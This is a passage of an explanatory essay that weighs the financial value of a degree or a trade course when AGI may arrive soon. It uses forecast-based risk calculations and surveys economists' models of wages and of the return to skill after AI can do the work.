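Comparing workers at the same company gives better evidence of a cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole company, such as a bad year or expensive loans. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady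 or grew. That pattern fits the idea that AI does the simple tasks companies used to give to beginners. But the researchers measured which jobs AI could affect, not which employers used it, so a slump in demand for young programmers in particular would look much the same even if it had another cause.

The evidence on pay is weaker. The fall in young people's employment came with little change in wages. Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín found a link between AI and the falling college premium, but it is partial and noncausal. Ruth can reasonably worry about finding a first job, but nobody has shown that AI has already removed a large part of the return to a degree.

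### Turning a date into a yearly risk

If the yearly risk λ is constant, the chance of having escaped it by the median date is one half, so λ = 0.693/*m*, where *m* is the number of years until that date. The expert panel's median date of 2050 is 24 years from the end of 2026, which gives a risk of 2.9 percent a year. A median three years away, at the end of 2029, gives 23 percent a year. That date is near the middle of the fastest of three scenarios Todd described to 80,000 Hours, in which AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030. In another, AI that automates AI research comes only in the early 2030s, and in the third, progress stalls for decades.

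With these risks in the earlier calculation for Ruth's degree, the results are as follows.

| Forecast | Years to median | Yearly risk | Net value of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2050 | 24 | 2.9% | +$221,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 21 | 3.3% | +$199,000 |
| Expert panel, if AGI comes twice as soon | 12 | 5.8% | +$98,000 |
| AGI in late 2029 | 3 | 23% | −$59,000 |
| AGI in late 2027 | 1 | 69% | −$50,000 |

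The loss is smaller in the last row because Ruth would probably find out during her first two years and leave before paying for the rest.

Todd's finding that experts' forecasts were too slow does not by itself change her decision. The degree breaks even if the median forecast for AGI is about 6.3 years away, so the panel's 24 years would have to be almost four times too long before the degree lost money. Daniel's maintenance course comes out about $1,800 ahead even at the fourth row's risk of 23 percent a year. The panel's definition of AGI also leaves out most of the manual work he would do.

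The first row also overstates the risk implied by the experts' answers. Their median of 2050 assumed that AGI arrives this century, and they saw a 20 percent chance that it won't. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, while a constant 2.9 percent a year would give 31 and 50 percent. If Ruth uses the panel's dates, which imply a lower risk in the early years that matter most to her, the degree is worth about $275,000 more than it costs.

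### Why capability and obsolescence come at different times

The table assumes that a degree stops paying on the day AI can do the work, but employers may take years to adopt it. They have contracts to honor and old software to connect to the AI, and some have rules against sending data to AI companies. They also need someone to take responsibility for the AI's mistakes.

Price can also cause a delay, though probably a short one. AI meets the panel's definition even if it costs five times as much as a person. If the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, AI that starts at five times the human price would match it after about fourteen months.

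Suppose the median date for AGI is three years away, and Ruth's skill keeps paying for a fixed period after AGI arrives. If that period is five years, her expected loss from the degree shrinks from $59,000 to about $26,000. The degree breaks even if the period is a little over six years, and gains her about $80,000 if it is ten. So someone who expects AGI very soon could still advise her to enroll if they also think employers will be slow to adopt it.

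The degree is worth more to her if the lag is uncertain than if it is fixed at the same average length. If no lag and a ten-year lag are equally likely, the degree is worth about $11,000 more than it costs, although the average lag is only five years. The extra years of pay she gets with a ten-year lag outweigh the money she loses with no lag.

All of this assumes that Ruth gets hired. A company may keep its experienced translators for ten years after AI can do their work but stop hiring new ones in the first year. Ruth would then get none of the ten years of extra pay that the experienced staff would get. The payroll records and the count of missing jobs both suggest that employers cut back by hiring fewer people. For someone who hasn't started yet, the date that matters is when employers stop hiring beginners, which could come before AI can do the whole job.

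A skill can also lose its value long before AGI arrives. The panel's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. If AI masters Ruth's work ten years before the hardest occupation, a forecast of AGI overstates how long she has. She would be too optimistic if she added an adoption lag to an AGI date without allowing for this.

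She can't settle which forecasters are right, but she may be able to decide anyway. Suppose she considers only the panel's median and the three-year median, and treats each as a constant risk with no lag. If she gives the panel about a 21 percent chance of being right, the degree breaks even. At 50 percent, it is worth about $81,000 more than it costs. To turn it down on financial grounds, she would have to be nearly 80 percent confident in the early date, or have good reason to think employers will stop hiring people like her well before that date.

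## What happens to the pay for skill once AI can do the work?

In most of her calculations, Ruth has assumed that her degree adds $30,000 a year until its obsolescence date and little or nothing afterward. In several economists' models of the arrival of AGI, pay rises steeply before it falls, and people still earn wages after AI can do every job. But Ruth needs to know how much of that pay would come from her degree, and the models often leave that out.

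### Pay can rise before it falls

After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and total teller employment grew for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then declined, probably because customers moved to online banking. Cash machines complemented tellers' skill with customers, making it more useful, while online banking substituted for it. These job figures don't show whether tellers who were good with customers ever earned much more for it.

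A whole economy could follow a similar path. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which investment buys compute (the computing resources used to run AI), more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. 80,000 Hours reports that, with the default settings, wages rise about tenfold and then plunge in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do. If people remain necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely and everyone works on those tasks.

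The plunge depends on assuming that AI will eventually do every task, and that software alone can replace a person even where the job would need a robot. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and trusts the general pattern much more than the numbers. With the default settings, the simulated world starts by investing 20 percent of its output in AI, which the real world has not done. The *GATE* paper (2025) explains that the model has no wages as such. The curve that 80,000 Hours describes shows the extra output from one more worker, which matches the wage only if employers compete freely for staff.

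*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows why pay might rise and then fall. In the paper's model, AI takes over tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with those that need the least. This raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, so their labor becomes less scarce. At first the gain in output has the larger effect, and pay rises. Later the crowding has the larger effect, and pay falls unless investment in machines grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

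| Scenario | What AI takes over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Grows roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

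In the two AGI scenarios, pay ends up about 64 percent below its starting level. With no investment beyond the simulations' starting capital (machines, buildings and compute), pay would reach that floor even while there were still 18 percent of tasks that only people could do, because so many workers would be competing for them.

Under the same formulas, however, pay could reach about 800 times its starting level when machines do 99 percent of tasks, but only if each worker had nearly 2,000 times as much capital. When machines do 100 percent, pay drops to the floor no matter how much capital there is. Having a few tasks that only people can do therefore helps workers only if investment keeps pace with automation.

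The economist Philip Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh had no firm basis for the low level at which pay settles, because equally reasonable ways to set up the calculation give very different answers. The 64 percent is best read as an illustration.

Rising pay could make Ruth's degree a better investment. Suppose all pay rose tenfold over twelve years, and the cost of her degree and the extra income from it rose at the same rate. That growth, about 19 percent a year, would raise her break-even risk of obsolescence from 11 to about 30 percent a year. But fast growth usually raises interest rates too. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital eventually earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. If Ruth faced interest that high, the degree would lose money even with pay growing at 19 percent and no risk of obsolescence.

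All workers are alike in GATE and in Korinek and Suh's main model, so neither includes a return to skill, and the tenfold rise goes to everyone regardless of training. Korinek and Suh also consider an extension in which workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Workers earn the floor wage if AI can do their hardest task, while the rest all earn the same wage, which may keep rising. Training that keeps someone in the second group keeps gaining value until AI can do that person's hardest task, and then it is worth nothing.

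### A worker's pay as the cost of replacing them

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled what happens in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from an economy with many kinds of work, each of which people or compute can do. The amount of any one kind that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the human labor spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labor. If translating a document would take a person an hour and an AI 50 units of compute, α for an hour of translation is 50. For work that AI can't do at all, α is infinite.

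Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, which he defines as α becoming finite for every kind of work, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines need as part of the compute. He also thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI, but perhaps not to one that combined the abilities of the world's best therapists and was available day and night. Such an AI might be so expensive, though, that people would keep seeing human therapists.

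In his model, bottleneck work is work that must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, making deliveries, and doing science. The economy can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges, even if people value it highly.

Restrepo shows that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain if each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output, even when one of them is better at everything. That principle seems to imply that AI should do some kinds of work and leave the rest to people.

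Suppose people made all the deliveries and AI made all the goods. As compute grew, factories would produce more goods, but the number of deliveries wouldn't change. The price of a delivery would rise until a company could make more money by moving some of its compute from factories to deliveries. The same would happen with any other bottleneck work left entirely to people, though they might still do some of it alongside AI. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with trade theory. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

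From then on, people earn what it would cost to replace them. If an hour of someone's work saves α units of compute, and each unit is worth *A*, the hour is worth

wage = *A* × α.

People with several abilities would do whichever kind of work saves the most compute. People doing supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than *A* × α, because at any higher wage an employer would use compute instead.

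The economy keeps growing along with compute, but wages stop rising, so labor's share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or roughly 10<sup>28</sup> for everyone alive, while computers might eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. Wages would then be a tiny part of the economy, though they could still be higher in dollars than they are today.

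Restrepo's results describe a limit that the economy approaches, and Ruth will retire long before it gets there. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss how much we can learn from such results about a single century. Benzell gives a more than 90 percent chance that labor's share of income falls substantially within a hundred years of AGI, but a less than 10 percent chance that it falls to almost nothing.

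### What training would add

If people earn what it costs to replace them, the return to training is the difference between two replacement costs:

return = *A* × (α<sub>trained</sub> − α<sub>untrained</sub>).

Each α here is for the most compute-intensive work the person can do, with or without the training. The formula does not include how hard the skill was to learn.

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1. The other figures in this example are also invented.

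| Work | Training needed | Compute to replace a year of it | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | None | 30,000 units | $30,000 |
| Translation | Four years | 500 units | $500 |
| Conveyor repair | Three months | 42,000 units | $42,000 |

After four years of study, Ruth could earn no more than $500 a year as a translator. She would take a warehouse job at $30,000 instead, so her degree would add nothing to her pay. Daniel would earn $12,000 a year more than before, after only three months of training.

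Her degree might also qualify her for work that is harder to replace, such as interpreting at hospital bedsides, which would take 32,000 units a year. The degree would then earn her an extra $2,000 a year. Over forty years at 3 percent interest, that is worth about $41,000 today, far less than the $151,000 the degree costs. To break even, she would need to earn about $7,300 extra a year, so her work would have to take at least 37,300 units a year to replace.

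Some skills that are hard for people take machines very little computation. Korinek and Suh give the example of arithmetic. A basic computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Seeing feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation. Years of practice at mental arithmetic would therefore earn almost nothing in Restrepo's economy, while sorting mixed objects by sight might pay fairly well. But if everyone can sort objects without training, that pay is not a return to learning. Training raises people's pay only if it lets them do work that requires more computation from AI than the work they could already do.

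### A gradual or sudden change

The value of training also depends on how AI gets to that point. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In one, AI companies know how to automate the work but lack the compute to do it all. In the other, compute is plentiful, but companies are still waiting for algorithms that can do the work.

When compute is scarce, companies automate a kind of work only once doing so is worth the expense. AI takes over a worker's less compute-intensive tasks first, and the worker gradually moves to the tasks that remain. Pay for a skill may decline for a while each time, but it never drops suddenly. By the time AI starts on the last task, the worker's pay already equals the cost of replacing them. In this case, total wages rise throughout the transition.

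When algorithms limit automation, companies use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, so pay can rise or fall suddenly. People with skills that AI still lacks may earn very high wages for a time, because the economy badly needs work that only they can do. Once AI can do every task that uses a skill, wages for that skill fall to the cost of having AI do the work.

A temporary shortage favors training that is quick to finish. Suppose repair technicians earn $20,000 a year more than warehouse workers for the next three years, and then the gap shrinks to $2,000. If Daniel starts his course now, he earns about $55,000 extra before the drop, against a cost of $13,000. If he waits a year, he still earns $35,000 extra. A similar three-year shortage of people with Ruth's degree would end before she graduated.

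In practice Daniel might get less. Restrepo's model assumes that the number of people with each skill never changes, so nobody in it can retrain to take advantage of a shortage. If thousands of other warehouse workers took the same three-month course, the extra $20,000 could disappear well before AI learned to repair conveyors.

The transition may combine both cases. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models. With efficient open models, the number would be in the billions. The world has more than three billion workers, so for a while there may not be enough compute to replace everyone whose job requires the best models. But pay for other work could drop as soon as a cheaper model can do it well enough.

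### If AI keeps getting cheaper

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually settles at some level above zero. If it kept falling by the same proportion for all work, wages would not change. For example, if better algorithms halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and its price would double, so the cost of replacing a worker would stay the same.

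A skill loses value when AI gets better at it faster than at other work. If the compute needed for conveyor repair fell from 42,000 units to 21,000 and nothing else changed, Daniel would earn more by going back to the warehouse, and his course would no longer add to his pay. So a skill could become obsolete even after AGI if AI kept improving unevenly.

For now, AI is also becoming cheaper in dollars. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, compared with the fourfold fall Genewein and colleagues assume. Epoch AI measured this on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of automating Daniel's repairs may fall much more slowly.

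In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that the transition could take a long time. They cite a study estimating that employing people for jobs that computer vision can already do will make financial sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. They also doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013.

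Epoch AI's figures suggest a shorter delay, at least for the kinds of tasks it measured. If costs fall thirteenfold each year instead of halving, a cost gap that would have taken twenty years to close closes in about five and a half. Most of the efficiency gains have come from better algorithms. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as 22,000 times more compute, while hardware became 45 times more efficient. They expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits eventually but give no date.

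### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it. He imagines a zone without AGI where a small group of people work as they did before and produce as much. If wages outside were lower than what these people produce, the economy could increase its output by moving more people into the zone, so it would not be using its workers efficiently. A competitive economy would use them efficiently, so total wages outside must be at least as high as before.

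"Before" here means an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that workers already benefit from partial automation, so full automation might leave them worse off than they are now. Both claims could be true, as Korinek and Suh's model illustrates. In the model, pay is 0.5 when machines do no tasks, 1.4 at the start of the simulations, when machines do 61 percent of tasks, and 0.5 again when machines do them all. Workers would then earn no less than they would without automation, which is all Restrepo's argument establishes, but almost two-thirds less than at the start of the simulations.

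Thompson and colleagues also question whether people would be paid what their work is worth. If the owners of AI companies gained enough political power, they might be able to pay less than that. Ruth could then lose income even if her skill still saved a lot of compute.

Scarce land and energy could reduce wages further. Restrepo's argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but people in a zone without AGI would still need land, and AI companies would bid for it too. Benzell likewise suspects that a very powerful AI economy would use up resources that people need to work productively. Still, he put the chance that average wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70 percent before discussing the paper and 71 percent afterward.

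Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of workers. Suppose output depends on labor, capital and land, and land accounts for a tenth of income. If labor and capital both grew a hundredfold on the same amount of land, wages would fall by 37 percent, to 100<sup>−0.1</sup> of their old level. Technology would have to become 58 percent more productive to restore them. Barnett expects rapid innovation to offset the drop for many years, but he thinks it will eventually run into physical limits.

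He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below survival level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He argues that comparative advantage would not prevent this, because it implies only that people and AI can gain from trading with each other, and people could gain and still be unable to afford food. Trammell considers the resource problem weak at present, since only a small share of output pays for natural resources. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from land together would still rise. That would help landowners more than people who have a degree but no land.

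### Why higher average pay may not reward skill

Even if Restrepo is right about total wages, the return to any one skill could fall, because AI can raise average pay by making a skill less necessary. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) find this kind of effect in a model in which workers have several skills, choose occupations and learn on the job. They estimated the model from data that track the same workers over time. In the model, AI can help with tasks, take them over, or make them simpler. Average wages rise and wage inequality narrows in every scenario they try, from slow to rapid AI progress. Inequality narrows mainly because AI makes tasks simpler, so less skilled people can do them.

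Trammell describes an economy in which the pay gap could widen or narrow. One group of workers becomes more productive as machines improve, and its pay rises. A second group competes with machines that can replace it completely, and its pay may stagnate or fall. If almost everyone is in the second group, full automation could lower pay for nearly all workers. Training that moves someone from the second group to the first would become steadily more valuable. But someone who spends four years qualifying for a job in the second group could end up worse off than someone who never studied.

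The return to a skill may also change direction more than once. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) describes how machines may take over moderately complex tasks first, because people do the simplest ones cheaply and machines cannot yet do the hardest. Better machines then push jobs and pay toward the simplest and hardest work, and the gap between skilled and unskilled pay does not move steadily in one direction. So Ruth can't assume that the recent decline in the college premium will continue, or that automation will affect every degree in the same way, since training for moderately complex work could lose its value while training for the hardest work gains.

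## Which skills might keep or gain value?

Ruth still has to choose what to study, and her choice may determine whether AI raises or lowers the return to her degree. AI complements a skill when better AI raises the return to it, and substitutes for a skill when better AI lowers that return. Several writers have tried to work out which skills AI will complement, and for how long.

### Four tests for a skill

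In his 2025 guide for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that a skill is most likely to gain value if it is hard for AI, people need it to deploy AI, customers would buy far more of what it produces, and few other people can learn it quickly. He looks for skills that meet at least two of these conditions, and ideally all four.

Hand tailoring will be hard for AI to copy, but better AI doesn't increase the need for tailors. Todd expects pay for that kind of skill to rise about as fast as incomes in general. Someone who can organize a team of AI workers and catch their mistakes may do better, because they can direct more work as AI becomes more capable.

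Demand matters because AI cuts the human time each piece of work takes. If AI halves the hours an accountant spends on a tax return, clients will still file only once a year, so half the work disappears. But even growing demand does little for workers whose skill has become easy to learn. When Uber made taxis cheaper and more convenient, people took many more rides, but drivers' pay still fell as satellite navigation spread.

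The skills Todd considers promising include using AI to solve real problems, leadership, judgment about what an audience will like, getting things done in government, and complex physical work. He also recommends general habits such as organizing yourself and learning quickly. He is less sure about programming, applied mathematics, routine office work, animation, driving and translation. One analysis he cites found that AI had reduced demand for translators, though their total employment was still growing in 2025.

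Two parts of this advice conflict for anyone who expects AGI soon. A skill that takes years to learn protects people who have it from competition, but it also takes longer to raise their pay, and Todd himself urges caution about long training such as medical school or a PhD. Relevant experience can shorten the training. Daniel has worked around conveyors for years, so he may learn to repair them faster than most people he would compete with.

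### Skill that comes from first-hand experience

In 2021, IKEA introduced a chatbot that soon handled about 47 percent of customers' questions. The company retrained 8,500 call center workers as remote interior designers. In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) asks why AI took over the call center work but not the design work, which is, if anything, less complex by the usual measures.

Wong argues that people learn some skills from records and others only by living through situations. AI can learn facts, procedures and standard analysis from books and files. A teacher who senses that a pupil has stopped listening is using the second kind of skill. A recording may show what the teacher did next, but it doesn't contain what the teacher felt. Wong concludes that AI has none of this first-hand skill, however much compute it uses.

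In his model, each task combines knowledge, *D*, with first-hand skill, *H*. Sometimes each is nearly useless without the other, as when a doctor has to tell a patient about a cancer. One version of his formula for such tasks is

output = 2 / (1/*D* + 1/*H*).

A doctor with one unit of each produces 1. An AI with ten units of knowledge and no first-hand skill produces nothing. In other tasks, one can replace the other. A caller who wants to know when a sofa will arrive needs little empathy if the answer is right, and there the formula might be

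output = (½√*D* + ½√*H*)<sup>2</sup>.

The same AI now produces 2.5, against the person's 1.

Pay for first-hand skill rises in the model because AI makes everything else cheap. People spend a growing share of their income on work that still needs a person, and the number of people available to do it is limited. In Wong's main simulation, inflation-adjusted pay for first-hand skill eventually reaches about 4.5 times its old level. Pay for knowledge first falls to 94 percent of its old level. It then rises to 3.3 times the old level because doctors and others in protected jobs still need knowledge.

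These figures depend heavily on the share of tasks that AI can never do, which Wong assumes is half. If the share is a quarter, pay for first-hand skill rises fifteenfold, and if it is 65 percent, pay rises only 2.6-fold. If the tasks AI can never do relied mostly on knowledge, pay for knowledge would rise more than pay for first-hand skill.

The protection is permanent only if AI has no first-hand skill at all. If the AI in the cancer example had one hundredth of the doctor's first-hand skill, it would produce about 2 percent as much as the doctor. Wong's model gives each task to whoever produces more per dollar, so the AI would get the task once it cost less than a fiftieth as much as the doctor. That would take less than three years if both cost the same at first and the AI's cost fell by three quarters each year. The formula overstates the AI's value to real patients, since fifty clumsy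 conversations don't add up to one good one, but the doctor's protection would still not be guaranteed.

The figure may not be zero. Patients and employers pay for a good response, whatever produces it. An AI might learn from millions of recorded conversations which replies help, and then reply well without sensing anything. Todd notes that people already often rate AI as more empathetic than humans. Wong points to an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those working without it to reach the right answer on a task that combined an executive's interview with company data. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

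Wong's data on 746 occupations support the more modest point that popular measures of exposure to AI largely miss how much a job involves dealing with people, such as by caring for, teaching or persuading them. He scored each occupation on this and found that the measures mainly track how complex the thinking in a job is. They rate nurses and teachers about as exposed as clerks and paralegals, so Ruth could easily rule out a good degree by relying on a ranking of exposed jobs.

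### Checking what AI produces

AI may soon design a bridge at almost no cost, but someone will still have to check that the design is safe. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check AI's work. They sort jobs by how hard the work is to automate and how hard the result is to check.

| | Results easy to check | Results hard to check |
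|---|---|---|
| **Easy to automate** | Pay falls to the cost of compute | Experts look for hidden faults and accept liability |
| **Hard to automate** | People set goals and direct AI | People offer status, meaning or human contact |

As in Restrepo's model, being hard to learn does little to protect a skill's value. A hard calculation with a checkable answer, for example, belongs in the top left of the table. An engineer who approves an AI's bridge design is paid to guarantee it, and can safely do so only because long experience lets them spot faults.

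Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University who has programmed for forty years, tells students to leave college "as close to middle-aged as possible" in their thinking (*Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, 2026). He argues that years of difficult practice teach people to notice weak arguments and missing cases, and that a beginner using the same AI as an expert may fail without knowing it. He uses AI to learn about geology or architecture but works through his own subject by hand. His evidence is his own experience and what colleagues have told him, and most of them learned their subjects long before AI could help.

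The value of checking also depends on how often AI makes mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 designs, each mistake costs $10,000, and an expert catches four-fifths of them. The expert then saves $40,000 per hundred designs. If AI improves until it makes one mistake in a thousand designs, the saving falls to $800 per hundred. The expert would have to check fifty times as many designs to save as much as before. That could happen, since cheap designs might lead people to order many more, but the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

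Experts also help train their replacements. Each time an engineer rejects a design and explains why, the employer gains data that can teach AI to avoid the fault. An engineer who refused to give these explanations would lose pay now and achieve little, because other engineers would keep supplying them. Catalini and colleagues call the extra pay for work that AI can't yet measure "precarious" for a similar reason. They also expect a few top experts to check the output of many AI workers, while average expertise loses value. Ruth would be unwise to base her expected pay on what the best checkers earn.

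### Skills that AI can teach

AI can also make skills easier to learn, but perhaps mostly the skills whose pay it lowers. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a school that divides students' time between two subjects. AI makes one of them, such as programming, easier to teach but also lowers the pay for it. A school that considers only learning speed and today's wages gives programming more time as AI improves, while a school that foresaw future wages would give it less. The gap between the two, which Peterson calls the mismatch, grows as AI spreads. It would be 0.25 if the first school spent 60% of its time on programming and the second spent 35%.

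That result follows almost directly from his assumption that the loss of pay outweighs the gain in teaching, so a lot depends on whether the skills AI helps to teach are also the ones whose pay it lowers. Peterson ran a pilot survey of 20 educators, recruited for convenience, who each rated how much AI would help to teach eight skills. The ratings covered 90 skills, so each skill received fewer than two on average. He compared them with AI language models' ranking of how replaceable each skill would be over the next five to ten years. The rank correlation was 0.377, so in roughly seven out of ten pairs, the skill that AI could teach better was also the more replaceable one. The survey included no data on pay, and Peterson calls the evidence only suggestive.

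The overlap is plausible, because AI both teaches and works well where answers are easy to check. But a skill that becomes quicker to learn can pay much less and still be a good investment. At an obsolescence risk of 10 percent a year, Ruth's degree was worth $12,000 more than it cost. If AI tutoring cut the degree from four years to two at the same yearly cost, and the extra pay halved to $15,000, it would be worth about $18,000 more than it cost. She would start earning sooner, when the skill was more likely to still be worth something.

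Peterson also considers a case in which basic knowledge and top expertise pay, but intermediate skill earns little because AI replaces it. Todd similarly suggests that a month or two of studying programming may have become more valuable, even if years of study have become less so. At an obsolescence risk of 20 percent, a four-year degree would have to add about $60,000 a year to earnings to break even, while a two-month course at the same yearly cost would have to add only about $1,600.

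### AI's abilities are not fixed

Michael Dickens thinks planning around AI's current weaknesses is a basic mistake. In Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), he points out that AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and couldn't write programs on its own until 2025. That record suggests AI will learn to do things it is bad at now, as well as get better at what it already does. Dickens is especially doubtful about plans that take several years and depend on AI doing one part of the work while people do the rest. A four-year degree chosen because it complements today's AI is such a plan.

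*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) uses an economic model to show why the direction of AI progress matters for pay. In the model, each problem has two parts, and a person and an AI may solve it together. Suppose AI can solve 90 percent of first parts and 30 percent of second parts, while an expert can solve 70 percent of second parts. If the difficulty of one part is unrelated to the difficulty of the other, AI solves 27 percent of problems alone and 63 percent with the expert's help. The expert helps solve about half of the problems that AI can't solve alone, and in the model, an expert who advises AI earns in proportion to that share.

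If AI becomes perfect at first parts, the share rises to 57 percent, so the expert earns more. If AI instead improves from 30 to 50 percent on second parts, the share drops to 33 percent. Once AI reaches 70 percent, this expert is no longer needed.

The result can differ if people and AI can only exchange complete answers, not combine partial ones. In that case, if AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong area, its progress in its weak area may raise their pay, because workers who ask it for help get a usable answer more often. Ide and Talamàs say existing studies of people working with AI don't show which case is more realistic.

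Dickens doesn't claim to know which abilities AI will gain or in what order. His argument is a reason to assume that even the skills that look safest have some risk of becoming obsolete, and to prefer skills whose benefits soon outweigh the effort of learning them.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In one of the best-known attempts to predict which jobs computers would take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne treated persuasion, negotiation, caring for others and reading people's reactions as obstacles to automation. They also expected creative work to be hard to automate. Todd argues that both ideas now look too simple, since therapy chatbots are among the most popular uses of AI and language models write well in many styles.

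The list turned out to be a poor forecast of what AI could do, but it may have been better career advice. The popularity of a therapy chatbot doesn't prove that therapists earn less. Research that Wong cites found that jobs needing social skills had faster growth in both pay and employment from 1980 to 2012, before the current wave of AI. People who trained for those jobs could have earned back the cost of their training many times over before chatbots became useful.

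Todd's list of AI's weaknesses is only about a year and a half old. In 2025 he wrote that AI could handle software tasks of roughly an hour and was poor at novel conceptual insights. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and Philosophical Multicore describes AI as settling century-old mathematical conjectures every week. A student who started a degree in fall 2025 because AI couldn't have original ideas would have lost that reason before the end of her second year.

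Other AI weaknesses have lasted longer. Todd expected AI to struggle most with long, messy projects that have no clear measure of success, such as building a company. METR's staff found none of the tests that AI designed for them useful, which fits his view, although designing a test is a much smaller job than running a company. Todd also warned at the time that AI was improving quickly at messy work, so Dickens's criticism of treating AI's abilities as fixed doesn't apply to him.

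Skill at writing prompts, the instructions people give to AI, lost its value unusually fast. Dickens recalls that in 2023, "LLM whisperers" could get much more out of language models than most people could, and some worked hard to learn how. Within a couple of years, the models understood plain requests and the special phrasing hardly mattered. He gives no figures for what the skill had earned. A student who follows Todd's advice to learn to use AI could also end up with a skill that loses its value, if they learn only the quirks of current models. Knowing what a customer needs, or what a correct answer looks like, doesn't depend on which model is in use.

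About ten years before the 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours told readers to learn programming and data science, and demand for both rose sharply soon afterward. Todd now calls the outlook for those skills uncertain. But anyone who followed the earlier advice promptly may have had close to a decade of higher pay, which would more than cover the cost of most courses.

### Robots and the trades

Many people now advise students to learn a trade because robots lag behind AI that does office work. Todd gives two reasons for the lag. The internet holds vast amounts of text but no similar store of data on physical movement, and companies would have to build about a billion robots to automate all manual work.

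The shortage of data is easing. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described the hardest problem in robotics as getting robots to do even simple tasks in new places or with new objects. In September 2026 another company, Figure, reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed only 9 percent.

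These are the company's own results, and a 56 percent completion rate would be far too low for an electrician. Wiring a house badly is also much more dangerous than folding a towel badly. Still, the gap between 9 and 56 percent suggests that more data can do much to solve the problem that Physical Intelligence described.

Humanoid robots are still few, but their number is growing fast. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites a research firm's estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier. Most humanoids today are research machines, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers. The total would reach a billion in about seven years if shipments kept growing at that rate, or in a little over thirteen if they only doubled each year. It could take longer, because growth usually slows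 as an industry gets larger. But a trade could lose its value long before there were enough robots for every manual job.

Contractors' use of robots on building sites more than doubled in 2026, according to a survey report covered by the trade magazine Contractor (2026). Small machines that repeat one task have had the most success so far, but Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that this is starting to change. Building sites are still among the hardest places for a machine to work alone, an industry source told Athow and Hale (2026) in *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments*. Robots will probably take longer to replace a tradesperson who repairs old wiring in a different house each day than one who does the same job on every floor of a new tower.

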